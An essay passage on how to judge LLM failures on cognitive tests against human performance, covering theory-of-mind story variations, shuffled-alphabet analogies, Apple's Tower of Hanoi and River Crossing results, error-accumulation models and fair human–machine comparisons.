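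Ullman changed details in Kosinski's own stories. In the original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the end of the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman then made the bag out of transparent plastic and stated that you could see what was inside, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%. In another version, the bag was opaque again but Sam couldn't read, and GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 98%.

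GPT-3.5 did better on a different question about the transparent bag. When it had to complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loved eating, it preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported a failure on this question too. Ullman traced the mistake to a double space in the story's text, which was enough to change the answer to "chocolate". This is an unusually clear example of an auxiliary factor, since ignoring double spaces is not part of theory of mind. It also shows how fragile GPT-3.5's correct answers were.

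Ullman took the failures as a sign that GPT-3.5 had no robust theory of mind, and held that even a perfect score wouldn't settle the matter. But a model could go wrong about the transparent bag for more mundane reasons. It might not connect "transparent" with being able to see in, or it might not infer that somebody reading a label is also looking at the bag. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations one at a time in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They took 14 stories about transparent containers, added a few words that supplied one missing inference, and ran each version 20 times. In their printed example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam". She is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

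| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks, and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks, and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks, and visualises what is inside | 56% |

Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so GPT-4's 20% means it favoured the wrong answer. Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so misunderstanding the word doesn't account for the failures. When the story said that Anna recognised the contents, GPT-4 scored 90%, about the same as on the ordinary stories with opaque containers. The last two rows, which are controls that Pi and colleagues added afterwards, show that a longer story or another mention of Anna's mind would have helped much less. GPT-3.5 improved only from 22% to 54%, so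 failing to infer that Anna recognised the contents was at most part of its problem.

A model could reach the 90% without considering what Anna knows, because once she knows what is in the container, reporting the contents gives the right answer. But a model that always reported the contents would fail the opaque stories, where the label is the right answer. GPT-4 did well on both, so it was distinguishing between a character who knew and one who didn't, at least when the story made the difference plain. Pi and colleagues conclude that it was doing more than matching the stories to familiar text.

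Pi and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 had passed. They say that inferring that someone who looks into a transparent container will recognise what is there is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. Whether GPT-4's failure can be excused depends on whether they are right. If the inference is part of theory of mind, the original 20% is a real failure of that ability and the experiment shows where it lies, but if it is general knowledge about seeing, the original stories were measuring the wrong thing. Pi and colleagues also mention a study by Strachan and colleagues in which people did rather poorly on the transparent version, so making the container transparent may be a less trivial change than it looks.

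All these results are about models from 2023 or earlier. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's alterations, because the published ones might have been in newer models' training data. The reasoning models did much better on altered stories. They failed completely on only two of the alterations, both based on Ullman's stories about a cat that someone moves while its owner, John, is out. In both, John can see where the cat is when he comes back, because the containers are transparent in one and the cat sits on them instead of in them in the other.

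De Haan and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that these two stories require the model to visualise the scene. One test would be to describe in words what is in John's line of sight, without saying what he notices, and to do the same in new stories. De Haan and colleagues also doubt that reasoning models have a new kind of theory of mind, and think it more plausible that these models find the right solution more consistently. If so, some of the earlier failures came from models that could have reached the answer but often didn't.

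Other researchers have dropped the stories and made the models play games. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had LLMs and people play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, against a computer-controlled employer who decides whether to inspect. The employer adapts, so a good player has to anticipate how it will react. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5's earnings weren't significantly different from those of 67 people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people. LLMs are known to be biased in the usual game, so the researchers removed this auxiliary factor before the test by replacing rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z.

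### The shuffled alphabet

Researchers have had a similar argument about analogies. In one kind of puzzle, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the solver has to change *ijkl* in the same way. Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 this and several other kinds of puzzle. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, including 57 undergraduates on the letter puzzles, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

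Critics suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar puzzles in its training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore reordered the alphabet to begin *x y l k w b f z t n* and end *p d i c s e*. If *bfzt* changes to *bfzn*, because *n* comes after *t*, then *pdic* should change to *pdis*. The puzzle works the same way, but it is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

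Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this more systematically. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always printed the new alphabet with the puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, while GPT-3 got 49% and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the normal one, but the models did much worse. On the hardest puzzles, the gap mostly disappeared, with people getting 26% right and GPT-4 getting 20%.

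Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributing the failures to difficulty with counting. They argued that to solve a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to work out that *t* is the ninth letter and *n* the tenth, and LLMs are notoriously bad at counting items in a list. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up the positions of letters. Its accuracy rose to about the human level, and was nearly the same on a second shuffled alphabet that they made up for the test.

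GPT-4 still got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong, but 23 of those errors (46%) followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Suppose that *xklyw* changes to *xylkw*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Answers like these also made up 39% of the errors that people made in Lewis and Mitchell's data, which is a reason not to read too much into the raw scores of either GPT-4 or people.

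Lewis and Mitchell were unconvinced. A solver can see that *n* follows *t* without knowing that *t* is the ninth letter, and the two researchers had checked whether the models could identify neighboring letters. GPT-4 was always right when asked directly for the next letter in an altered alphabet, and it was right about the previous letter 97% of the time even when the letters had moved. So it could already find the letters it needed for the simplest puzzles. It still had to notice the relation and apply it, which is what analogy consists of.

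Webb and colleagues' experiment also changed two things at once. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it couldn't use code, but let it reason at length first when it could. The second setup removed both the counting and the limit on computation, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the counting alone. They write that GPT-4 relied on code only to convert letters into positions, but in the example they print, it also used code to apply the rule and assemble the answer, although it had worked out the rule in ordinary words.

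One detail of their results does support the counting explanation. Some puzzles required skipping a letter when extending a sequence, and GPT-4 got nine out of ten of these wrong. In all nine, it could reason without a limit but didn't use code to measure the gap, and it took the gap to be one letter instead of two. It used code on the one it got right. Ten puzzles are very few, but they suggest that counting was an obstacle when letters were two places apart. When the letters were next to each other, I think Lewis and Mitchell have the stronger argument, since GPT-4 could already name a letter's neighbours.

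Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They point out that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take through the alphabet, but can look back at it on the page, which makes the task easier for them. That could explain some of the gap, but not Lewis and Mitchell's results on grids of digits, in which the solver fills in a missing entry. When the empty cell was moved from its usual place at the bottom right to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%, even though the change adds no counting. A defender might say that a system trained to continue text has trouble filling a gap in the middle of it. That is plausible, but it is a new excuse and needs its own experiment.

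Auxiliary factors can also make a model look more capable than it is. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which of two stories was a better analogy to a third. It was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. A test that always put the correct story first would have given GPT-4 a perfect score. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that with a better prompt, the larger versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 matched or exceeded human accuracy on these problems, although a few remained much harder for the models than for people.

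The evidence on shuffled alphabets is older than the evidence on theory of mind. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with children and adults on letter strings in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols, and Lewis and Mitchell report that the models did poorly on the unfamiliar versions. But those models date from 2024, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left reasoning models for later work. A reasoning model can write out an alphabet and step through it before answering, so it has a way around both obstacles that Webb and colleagues removed. The old scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

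### Can every failure be excused?

A critic may object that if counting, answer formats, short deadlines and double spaces can all excuse a failure, then no failure will ever count against a machine. This is a real danger, because every test requires something besides the ability it measures, and a defender can always blame the failure on that.

Anyone who excuses a failure should treat the excuse as a prediction. They should name the obstacle, remove it, and see whether performance recovers on new items. They may name the obstacle after the original failure, as happened with counting, but they must name it before this experiment. Otherwise they can try twenty prompts and report only the one that worked, which is the same selective reporting as trying a thousand questions and publishing only the worst answer. The items must be new because a prompt adjusted until it works on ten particular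 puzzles may not work on any others.

Bayes' rule shows how much a defender's case weakens if removing the obstacle blamed for a model's failure doesn't help. Suppose we think the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and that removing the obstacle would restore good performance 80% of the time if it has the ability and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If performance recovers, the probability that the model has the ability rises to 89%. If performance doesn't recover, the probability falls to 18%. After three such excuses have failed, assuming each is an independent test, it is about 1%.

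This result depends heavily on the 80%, which is reasonable only if the defender has good reason to blame this obstacle in particular. Someone who picks one of many possible obstacles almost at random might expect a recovery only 15% of the time, even if the system has the ability. A failed experiment would then lower the probability that the system has the ability only from 50% to 49%, so this defender could go on making excuses for a long time. But a successful experiment would raise it only to 60%.

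Recovery is also weak evidence of an ability if the same help would have raised the score of a system without it. In Li and colleagues' car wash tests, one prompt raised a model's score without making it any better at telling when the car was needed. In the inspection game, Sohail and colleagues prompted some models to predict the employer's next move, then used the prediction to select the best reply. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, yet its predictions were worse than tossing a coin, so the gain did not come from reading its opponent well. An experiment should therefore check that performance recovers for the reason offered as an excuse, as Pi and colleagues did when they had Anna recognise the label instead of the contents.

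Some help removes not only an obstacle but also the need for part of the ability being tested. An experiment alone cannot settle whether inferring what Anna recognises is part of theory of mind, because that depends on what the person making the claim means by the term. A fair evaluator would decide this before seeing the results and apply the same standard to people. If a child would lose the mark for failing to make the inference, GPT-4 should lose it too.

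The same rule can apply to critics. Someone who says that a model succeeded through a shortcut should name the shortcut, remove it, and see whether performance collapses. Ullman did this with the labels, and Lewis and Mitchell did it with the alphabet. But removing a shortcut can introduce a new obstacle. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, now warn that stories designed to trip models up may test general reasoning more than theory of mind. A collapse in performance therefore needs the same follow-up experiment as any other failure.

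Even if an excuse for a failure survives all this, it defends only the claim that the system has the ability. GPT-4 needed somebody to write that Anna recognised what was in the container. Storytellers rarely state such things, so anyone relying on GPT-4 to understand ordinary stories about people would still have got wrong answers.

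## Is "people fail at that too" a good reply?

Anyone who blames a machine's failure on an obstacle should remove the obstacle and test the machine again. "People fail at that too" seems to offer a defence without the experiment. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. People who have a certain ability sometimes fail a certain test of it.
2. We don't conclude from such a failure that they lack the ability.
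3. A machine has failed the same test under the same conditions, and we know of no difference between it and people that makes its failure more telling.
4. So we shouldn't conclude from this failure alone that the machine lacks the ability.

The reply "people fail at that too" shows that a failure doesn't by itself mean that a machine lacks an ability, but it gives no reason to think that the machine has it. We forgive people a slip in long multiplication because we have seen them get other products right, and we would need to see a machine do the same before excusing its slips.

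The first premise is about people who have the ability. Most people can't read Basque, but that doesn't defend a machine that can't read it either. The reply works only if we would still say that the people who fail have the ability.

Whether "people fail at that too" is a good reply also depends on how often people fail. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of having some ability. It would certainly fail the test without the ability, and with it would fail as often as people who have the ability. If half of those people fail, one failure lowers the probability that the machine has the ability from 50% to 33%. If only one in 100 of them fails, the probability drops to 1%. The reply is true in both cases, but it is a good defence only in the first.

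The discussion so far applies to claims about ability. The reply usually misses the point when the objection is "it makes too many mistakes for this job". A pharmacist who rejects a dose-checking program for that reason can agree that the program understands doses and that pharmacists make mistakes too.

### Linda the bank teller

Psychologists and philosophers argued about what human mistakes prove long before anyone argued about LLMs. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option,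 which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

If an LLM made this mistake, a critic might say that it has no grasp of probability. The critic would then have to say the same about most of the undergraduates, or explain why the LLM's mistake is worse.

Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, and 57% still made the error. Asking for counts instead of percentages helped more. In a problem about heart attacks among men in a health survey, 65% of people made the same kind of error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men were affected. Many people can evidently follow the rule, but whether they do depends a lot on how the question is asked.

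The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, that experiments like these can't show that people are irrational. He was writing about earlier experiments, including some of Tversky and Kahneman's. Cohen thought that our standards of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions, after they have thought them over and made them consistent. On his view, a theory of people's underlying competence in reasoning must rest on the same intuitions, so their competence can't fall short of the standards. Every mistake must then have some other source, such as an illusion, a lack of education, or an experimenter who applied the wrong standard.

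Defenders of machines can't simply use this argument. Cohen clears people of the charge because their intuitions set the standard, and nobody thinks that an LLM's outputs do. If Cohen is right, a person and a machine could give the same wrong answer about Linda, and only the machine's competence would be in doubt. That difference in treatment would be justified, but the justification is suspicious because no possible evidence could count against people's competence.

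The weaker point about auxiliary factors does carry over to machines, and someone defending a machine should look for evidence like the heart-attack problem.

### Apple's puzzles

Defenders of LLMs often used the "people too" reply in June 2025, after Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four logic puzzles that they could make gradually harder.

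The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the stack to another peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move onto it. So each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which makes the minimum for *n* disks 2^n − 1.

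In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

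The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero in all four puzzles. The collapse began at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping (24 moves), and three pairs in River Crossing (only 11 moves). In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse until 30 blocks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of room to write more.

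Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity. That is a claim about ability, so "people fail at that too" might be a good reply to it.

### The impossible crossings and the joke

One objection was plainly right. The original experiments included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Everyone fails an impossible puzzle, so by Bayes' rule failing one is no evidence about ability, and "people fail at that too" is a complete defence.

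Lawsen (2025) made the best-known statement of this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper went viral as a refutation of Apple's, but The Decoder, a news site, reports that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying it was intended as "obvious satire". A revised version admits a mistake in its formulas and a wrong assumption about what the models had to write down. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, mocks the people who went on sharing it as a serious rebuttal. They deserved some of the mockery, but the paper's point about River Crossing was true regardless of who wrote it or why.

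In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that their main finding still held because the models had mostly failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. This is a fair reply about the models they tested. However, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The failure at three pairs was therefore specific to certain models, and the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty for Gemini.

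Lawsen's other main objection concerned output limits. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the models Apple tested could produce at most about 64,000. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes ten tokens, so a model could write out the solution for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. At that rate, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight.

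Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that said it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. This probably explains some failures. It doesn't explain the typical one, because Shojaee and colleagues checked where the first wrong move came. With eight disks it came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that makes an illegal move there hasn't decided to save space. (They did remove puzzles with more than 12 disks from the later version.)

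Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be sure. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different abilities. A correct program is some evidence that a model knows, or at least remembers, the method, but no evidence that it can carry the method out for 255 moves.

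### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi, like long multiplication, gives small errors many chances to spoil the result. If each move is independently right with probability p, the chance of getting L moves right is p^L. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, apply this formula to the Tower of Hanoi. Two levels of accuracy give these chances of solving the whole puzzle:

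| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

Someone who gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right in the Tower of Hanoi clearly knows how to do the puzzle, but will fail at ten disks about two times in three. The "people fail at that too" reply is strongest here. We wouldn't say that this person can't reason, so we can't say it of a machine just because it fails at ten disks.

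The table also undermines a common reading of these results, because we should expect accuracy to collapse suddenly whether a model reasons or relies on superficial patterns. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. They still found sudden collapses, with accuracy often falling by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty. They hypothesized that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, while one that relies on superficial patterns should collapse abruptly. But by their own formula, a system that follows the right procedure and makes one slip in 1,000 moves will go from 77% at eight disks to 2% at 12, because the number of moves doubles with each disk.

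That doesn't mean the formula explains Apple's results. An eight-disk solution is two seven-disk solutions plus one move, so the success rate at eight disks should be roughly the square of the rate at seven. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* reports that Claude scored a little under 80% at seven disks. By the formula, it should have scored a little over 60% at eight, but it got almost none right.

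Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits badly, and they offer a different one. They suppose that a model gives slightly wrong weights to the earlier tokens it draws on. Because the same flaw acts on similar tokens again and again, the errors tend to push in the same direction and add up. The model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. For a task of length c, their formula is

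accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) ÷ Γ(q/2)

Here r measures how noisy the model is, q is roughly the number of ways in which its answer can go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Raju and Netrapalli didn't study Claude, but if we apply the formula anyway, a model that is right 80% of the time at 127 moves would be right 33% of the time at 255 moves if q is 2, and 9% of the time if q is 6. That is a much steeper fall than the simple formula gives, and closer to what happened.

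To check whether the models were failing to reason, Raju and Netrapalli gave them a version of the Tower of Hanoi that needed hardly any reasoning. The prompt explained how to use a move's number to work out which disk to move, and the models had to list only the first c moves for ten disks. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as c grew, and the decline followed the formula. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the models failed because small errors accumulated. The good fit gives this some support, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many declines. It also completely failed to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

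Shojaee and colleagues got a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. They gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, found that this didn't help, and took it as a sign of a deeper limitation. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus their argument was that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent", not that people have no limits. This is a better argument than pointing to the collapse, because "people fail at that too" answers it only if people fail in the same way.

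But the experiment with the algorithm is weak evidence for Mirzadeh's conclusion. If the models could already produce the method but made mistakes carrying it out, supplying it wouldn't help. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle tries moves and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't specify the next move, so a model that followed it correctly would still have had to do a lot of searching.

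The position of the first mistake is better evidence. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If it had been following one procedure with a constant error rate, its chance of completing the first 50 moves correctly wouldn't have depended on the number of disks. A few runs could differ by luck, but the pattern suggests that the model did something different when the puzzle was bigger. A person who understood the Tower of Hanoi might get bored or careless with 12 disks, but we would want evidence of that before using it to excuse the model.

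### Splitting up the work

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi into short stretches, so that Gemini only had to produce a few moves at a time, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution. If accumulated errors were the problem, catching them along the way should have helped.

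Dellibarda Varela and colleagues infer that output limits weren't the whole problem, which seems right, and that the models have an intrinsic weakness in reasoning, which doesn't follow as easily. Splitting 255 moves into short stretches still leaves 255 moves to get right, and nobody was correcting the mistakes. The endless loops are better evidence of a weakness, since a model that keeps repeating the same legal moves has lost track of the plan, not just written down the wrong disk.

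*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did correct its errors. It gave each move to a separate LLM call, asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes, and discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. The system completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without an error.

Voting can greatly reduce errors. Suppose each vote is independent and right 99% of the time, and there is only one wrong answer to choose from. If the winner needs a lead of three votes, it will be wrong about once in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of getting through 20 disks. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. Voting would help much less if the errors were correlated, because the same wrong answer would keep winning.

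This success belongs to the whole system, including the software that split up the puzzle and counted the votes, so it doesn't show that a single model could do the same in one go. But it shows that a collapse at eight disks was a poor guide to what people could build out of such models. We should expect one person's failures to be a similarly poor guide to what an organization can do, since a bank, for example, doesn't rely on one clerk to make a million entries without a mistake.

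### Calculators don't need excuses

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, accepts that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Neither he nor Shojaee and colleagues give figures, so we don't know how often people fail under the conditions that the models faced. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus argues that human errors don't matter here, because we have every right to expect machines to do things that we can't. Cars have more stamina than we do, calculators don't make mistakes in arithmetic, and ordinary programs solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. He accuses defenders of a "bait and switch" in which they promise AGI that will revolutionise the world and then ask for credit because humans make errors too.

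This is convincing as an argument about reliability. If someone needs a list of 255 correct moves, the alternative to an LLM is a ten-line program, so the human error rate is irrelevant. Whether a machine should also have to beat the person it replaces is a separate question. The accusation of bait and switch is also fair when the same people make both claims.

Calculation errors don't work as an argument that LLMs can't reason. Marcus says that humans shouldn't serve as calculators, but he doesn't conclude that humans can't reason. If an LLM's errors show only that it calculates badly, they are no more evidence that it can't reason than a person's errors would be.

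Marcus offers one reason to treat human and LLM failures differently. He says people often fail because they run out of memory, whereas LLMs have gigabytes of it. This is the right kind of argument because it is an objection to the third premise of the reply. But a system with a lot of storage can still lose track of where the disks are, just as a person with a library of books about the Tower of Hanoi can.

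Reliability also depends on which system we are judging. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised Apple's paper in a post called *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. As The Decoder reports, Chan asks why we should judge an LLM by itself when products such as ChatGPT let it run code. Marcus replies that code helps only in some cases, and that success with it is a victory for combining neural networks with traditional programs, which he has long recommended. He may be right about what deserves the credit, but a user who wants a correct answer needs to know how often the model and its tools together get things right.

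### Comparing machines with imaginary people

The reply "people fail at that too" is good at exposing a mistake that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, which is setting the standard for an ability by an exaggerated picture of what people can do. He uses the term in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), a paper about comparing humans with other animals, and later applied the idea to machines. Anthropofabulation adds a mistaken picture of people to anthropocentric bias, which can occur even when that picture is accurate.

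Chan's criticism of Apple's paper gives an example. In The Decoder's summary, Chan argues that people in the debate assume a system either really thinks or just memorises, and overlook the large area in between, where people do much of their thinking. People catch a ball using learned rules of thumb, without solving equations of motion. If relying on rules of thumb meant that a system couldn't reason, it would mean that people couldn't either.

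Another example is the headline *The Guardian* gave a version of Marcus's argument, "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". Marcus says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can do the Tower of Hanoi with practice, but he doesn't say with how many disks, and he advises beginners to start with just a few. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and broke down at eight, where Marcus says many people go wrong too. The headline suggests that children succeed where the models failed, which nobody in this dispute has shown.

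A charge of anthropofabulation still has to be checked by testing people, as Opper did with the car wash question. Defenders of AI can make the opposite mistake and understate what people can do. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say that River Crossing with 100 pairs would challenge human solvers, which is plausible, but they didn't test any.

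## What makes a test fair to both people and machines?

Giving people and Gemini the same written instructions for River Crossing wouldn't be enough to make the test fair. The tester would also have to decide whether to allow people pencil and paper. People without paper would be at a disadvantage, because Gemini could write out long stretches of working. But people with paper could sketch the river and slide coins across it, which Gemini couldn't do.

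Psychologists who compare different species have long had this problem. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of experiments on how rats, children and adults learn from rewards. Rats get water or cocaine, children get stickers, and adults get money. Paying everyone in dollars would treat them all the same, but the rats would have no reason to learn. The experimenters have to use different rewards to give each participant a similar reason to try.

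Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for each participant's limits, so that the result doesn't depend on them. Firestone argues that researchers rarely do this when they compare people with machines. One popular scheme scores programs on how "brain-like" they are, but a small child would almost certainly score low on it, despite having a human brain.

### Crossword puzzles that aren't there

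Firestone's cases come from programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a program label an orange as a power drill, and some concluded that machines see very differently from people. But the program received an exact number for every pixel, while people saw the picture only as well as the screen and their eyes allowed. Some of the changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues therefore looked for changes that would still cause errors in programs when the pictures first passed through a model of the human retina. The changes they found made a cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a brief glance.

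That experiment gave the machine a human limit, but researchers can also give people a machine's limits. Programs had confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, calling one arrangement of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle". A person would say that it wasn't a picture of anything, but the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose between the program's label and others from the list, people picked the program's label more often than chance. This makes the program's answer only slightly less strange, because people had a few labels to choose from while the program had hundreds, and a result can be better than chance without being much better.

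A fair test sometimes needs different material for people and machines. Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed people and programs smaller and smaller pieces of photographs. People's accuracy at naming the object dropped suddenly once the pieces shrank past a certain size, whereas the programs' accuracy fell gradually. The researchers took this as a fundamental difference, but they had selected the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces by testing a program instead, its accuracy also dropped suddenly. The program still relied on different parts of the photographs than people did, but that is a smaller difference than the one Ullman's team had claimed.

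Some differences between people and machines remain even after a test makes fair allowances for the machines. In a study by Kim and colleagues, nine programs had to learn whether two shapes in a simple drawing were the same. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best program was still no better than guessing after a million. Firestone considers the possible excuses for the programs and rejects them all. Eyesight doesn't explain the gap, both sides had the same two answers to choose from, and the drawings didn't obviously favour people, since even ducklings and insects can learn similar tasks. The programs all had one particular design, though, so the result is weak evidence about later systems.

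Such allowances don't help with a claim about reliability. When we're deciding whether to put a program in a car, it doesn't matter that a person couldn't have seen the change that caused its error.

### The keys that the man near the cabinets holds

A dispute about grammar shows how much preparation for a test can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", although "cabinets" is closer and "keys" comes first. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition consider the ability to nest one clause inside another like this a hallmark of human language.

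In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested 61 psychology students in Milan and an older kind of neural network trained on Italian Wikipedia. They checked whether the network gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong form. On the inner verb of the hardest sentences, it did worse than chance because it usually matched the verb to the outer subject. The students had to spot sentences with mistakes, and they did only marginally better than chance on the same verb (p = 0.028).

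*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) then tested four versions of GPT-2, an early LLM, on English sentences. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red". With three more words, such as "near the cabinets", they fell below chance on that verb when the man was singular and the other two nouns were plural. This experiment included no people, and the humans in the paper's title were the Italian students.

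Andrew Lampinen objected that the students and GPT-2 had received very different preparation. The students knew they were looking for mistakes. They practised on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and after each of the 540 test sentences, the screen showed whether they had been right. GPT-2 got only the beginning of a sentence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reports that Lampinen gave a later model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each question, and that it then did better than the students even on the hardest sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, models given examples also handled sentences more deeply nested than any the students had seen.

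The examples may have helped by showing the model what the experimenters wanted. People who write a sentence like this may well get the verb wrong, but a few correct examples suggest that the writer gets it right. Chinchilla was also more capable than GPT-2, which could account for some of the improvement. But Millière notes that GPT-3, though much larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance without examples, so a bigger model wasn't enough by itself.

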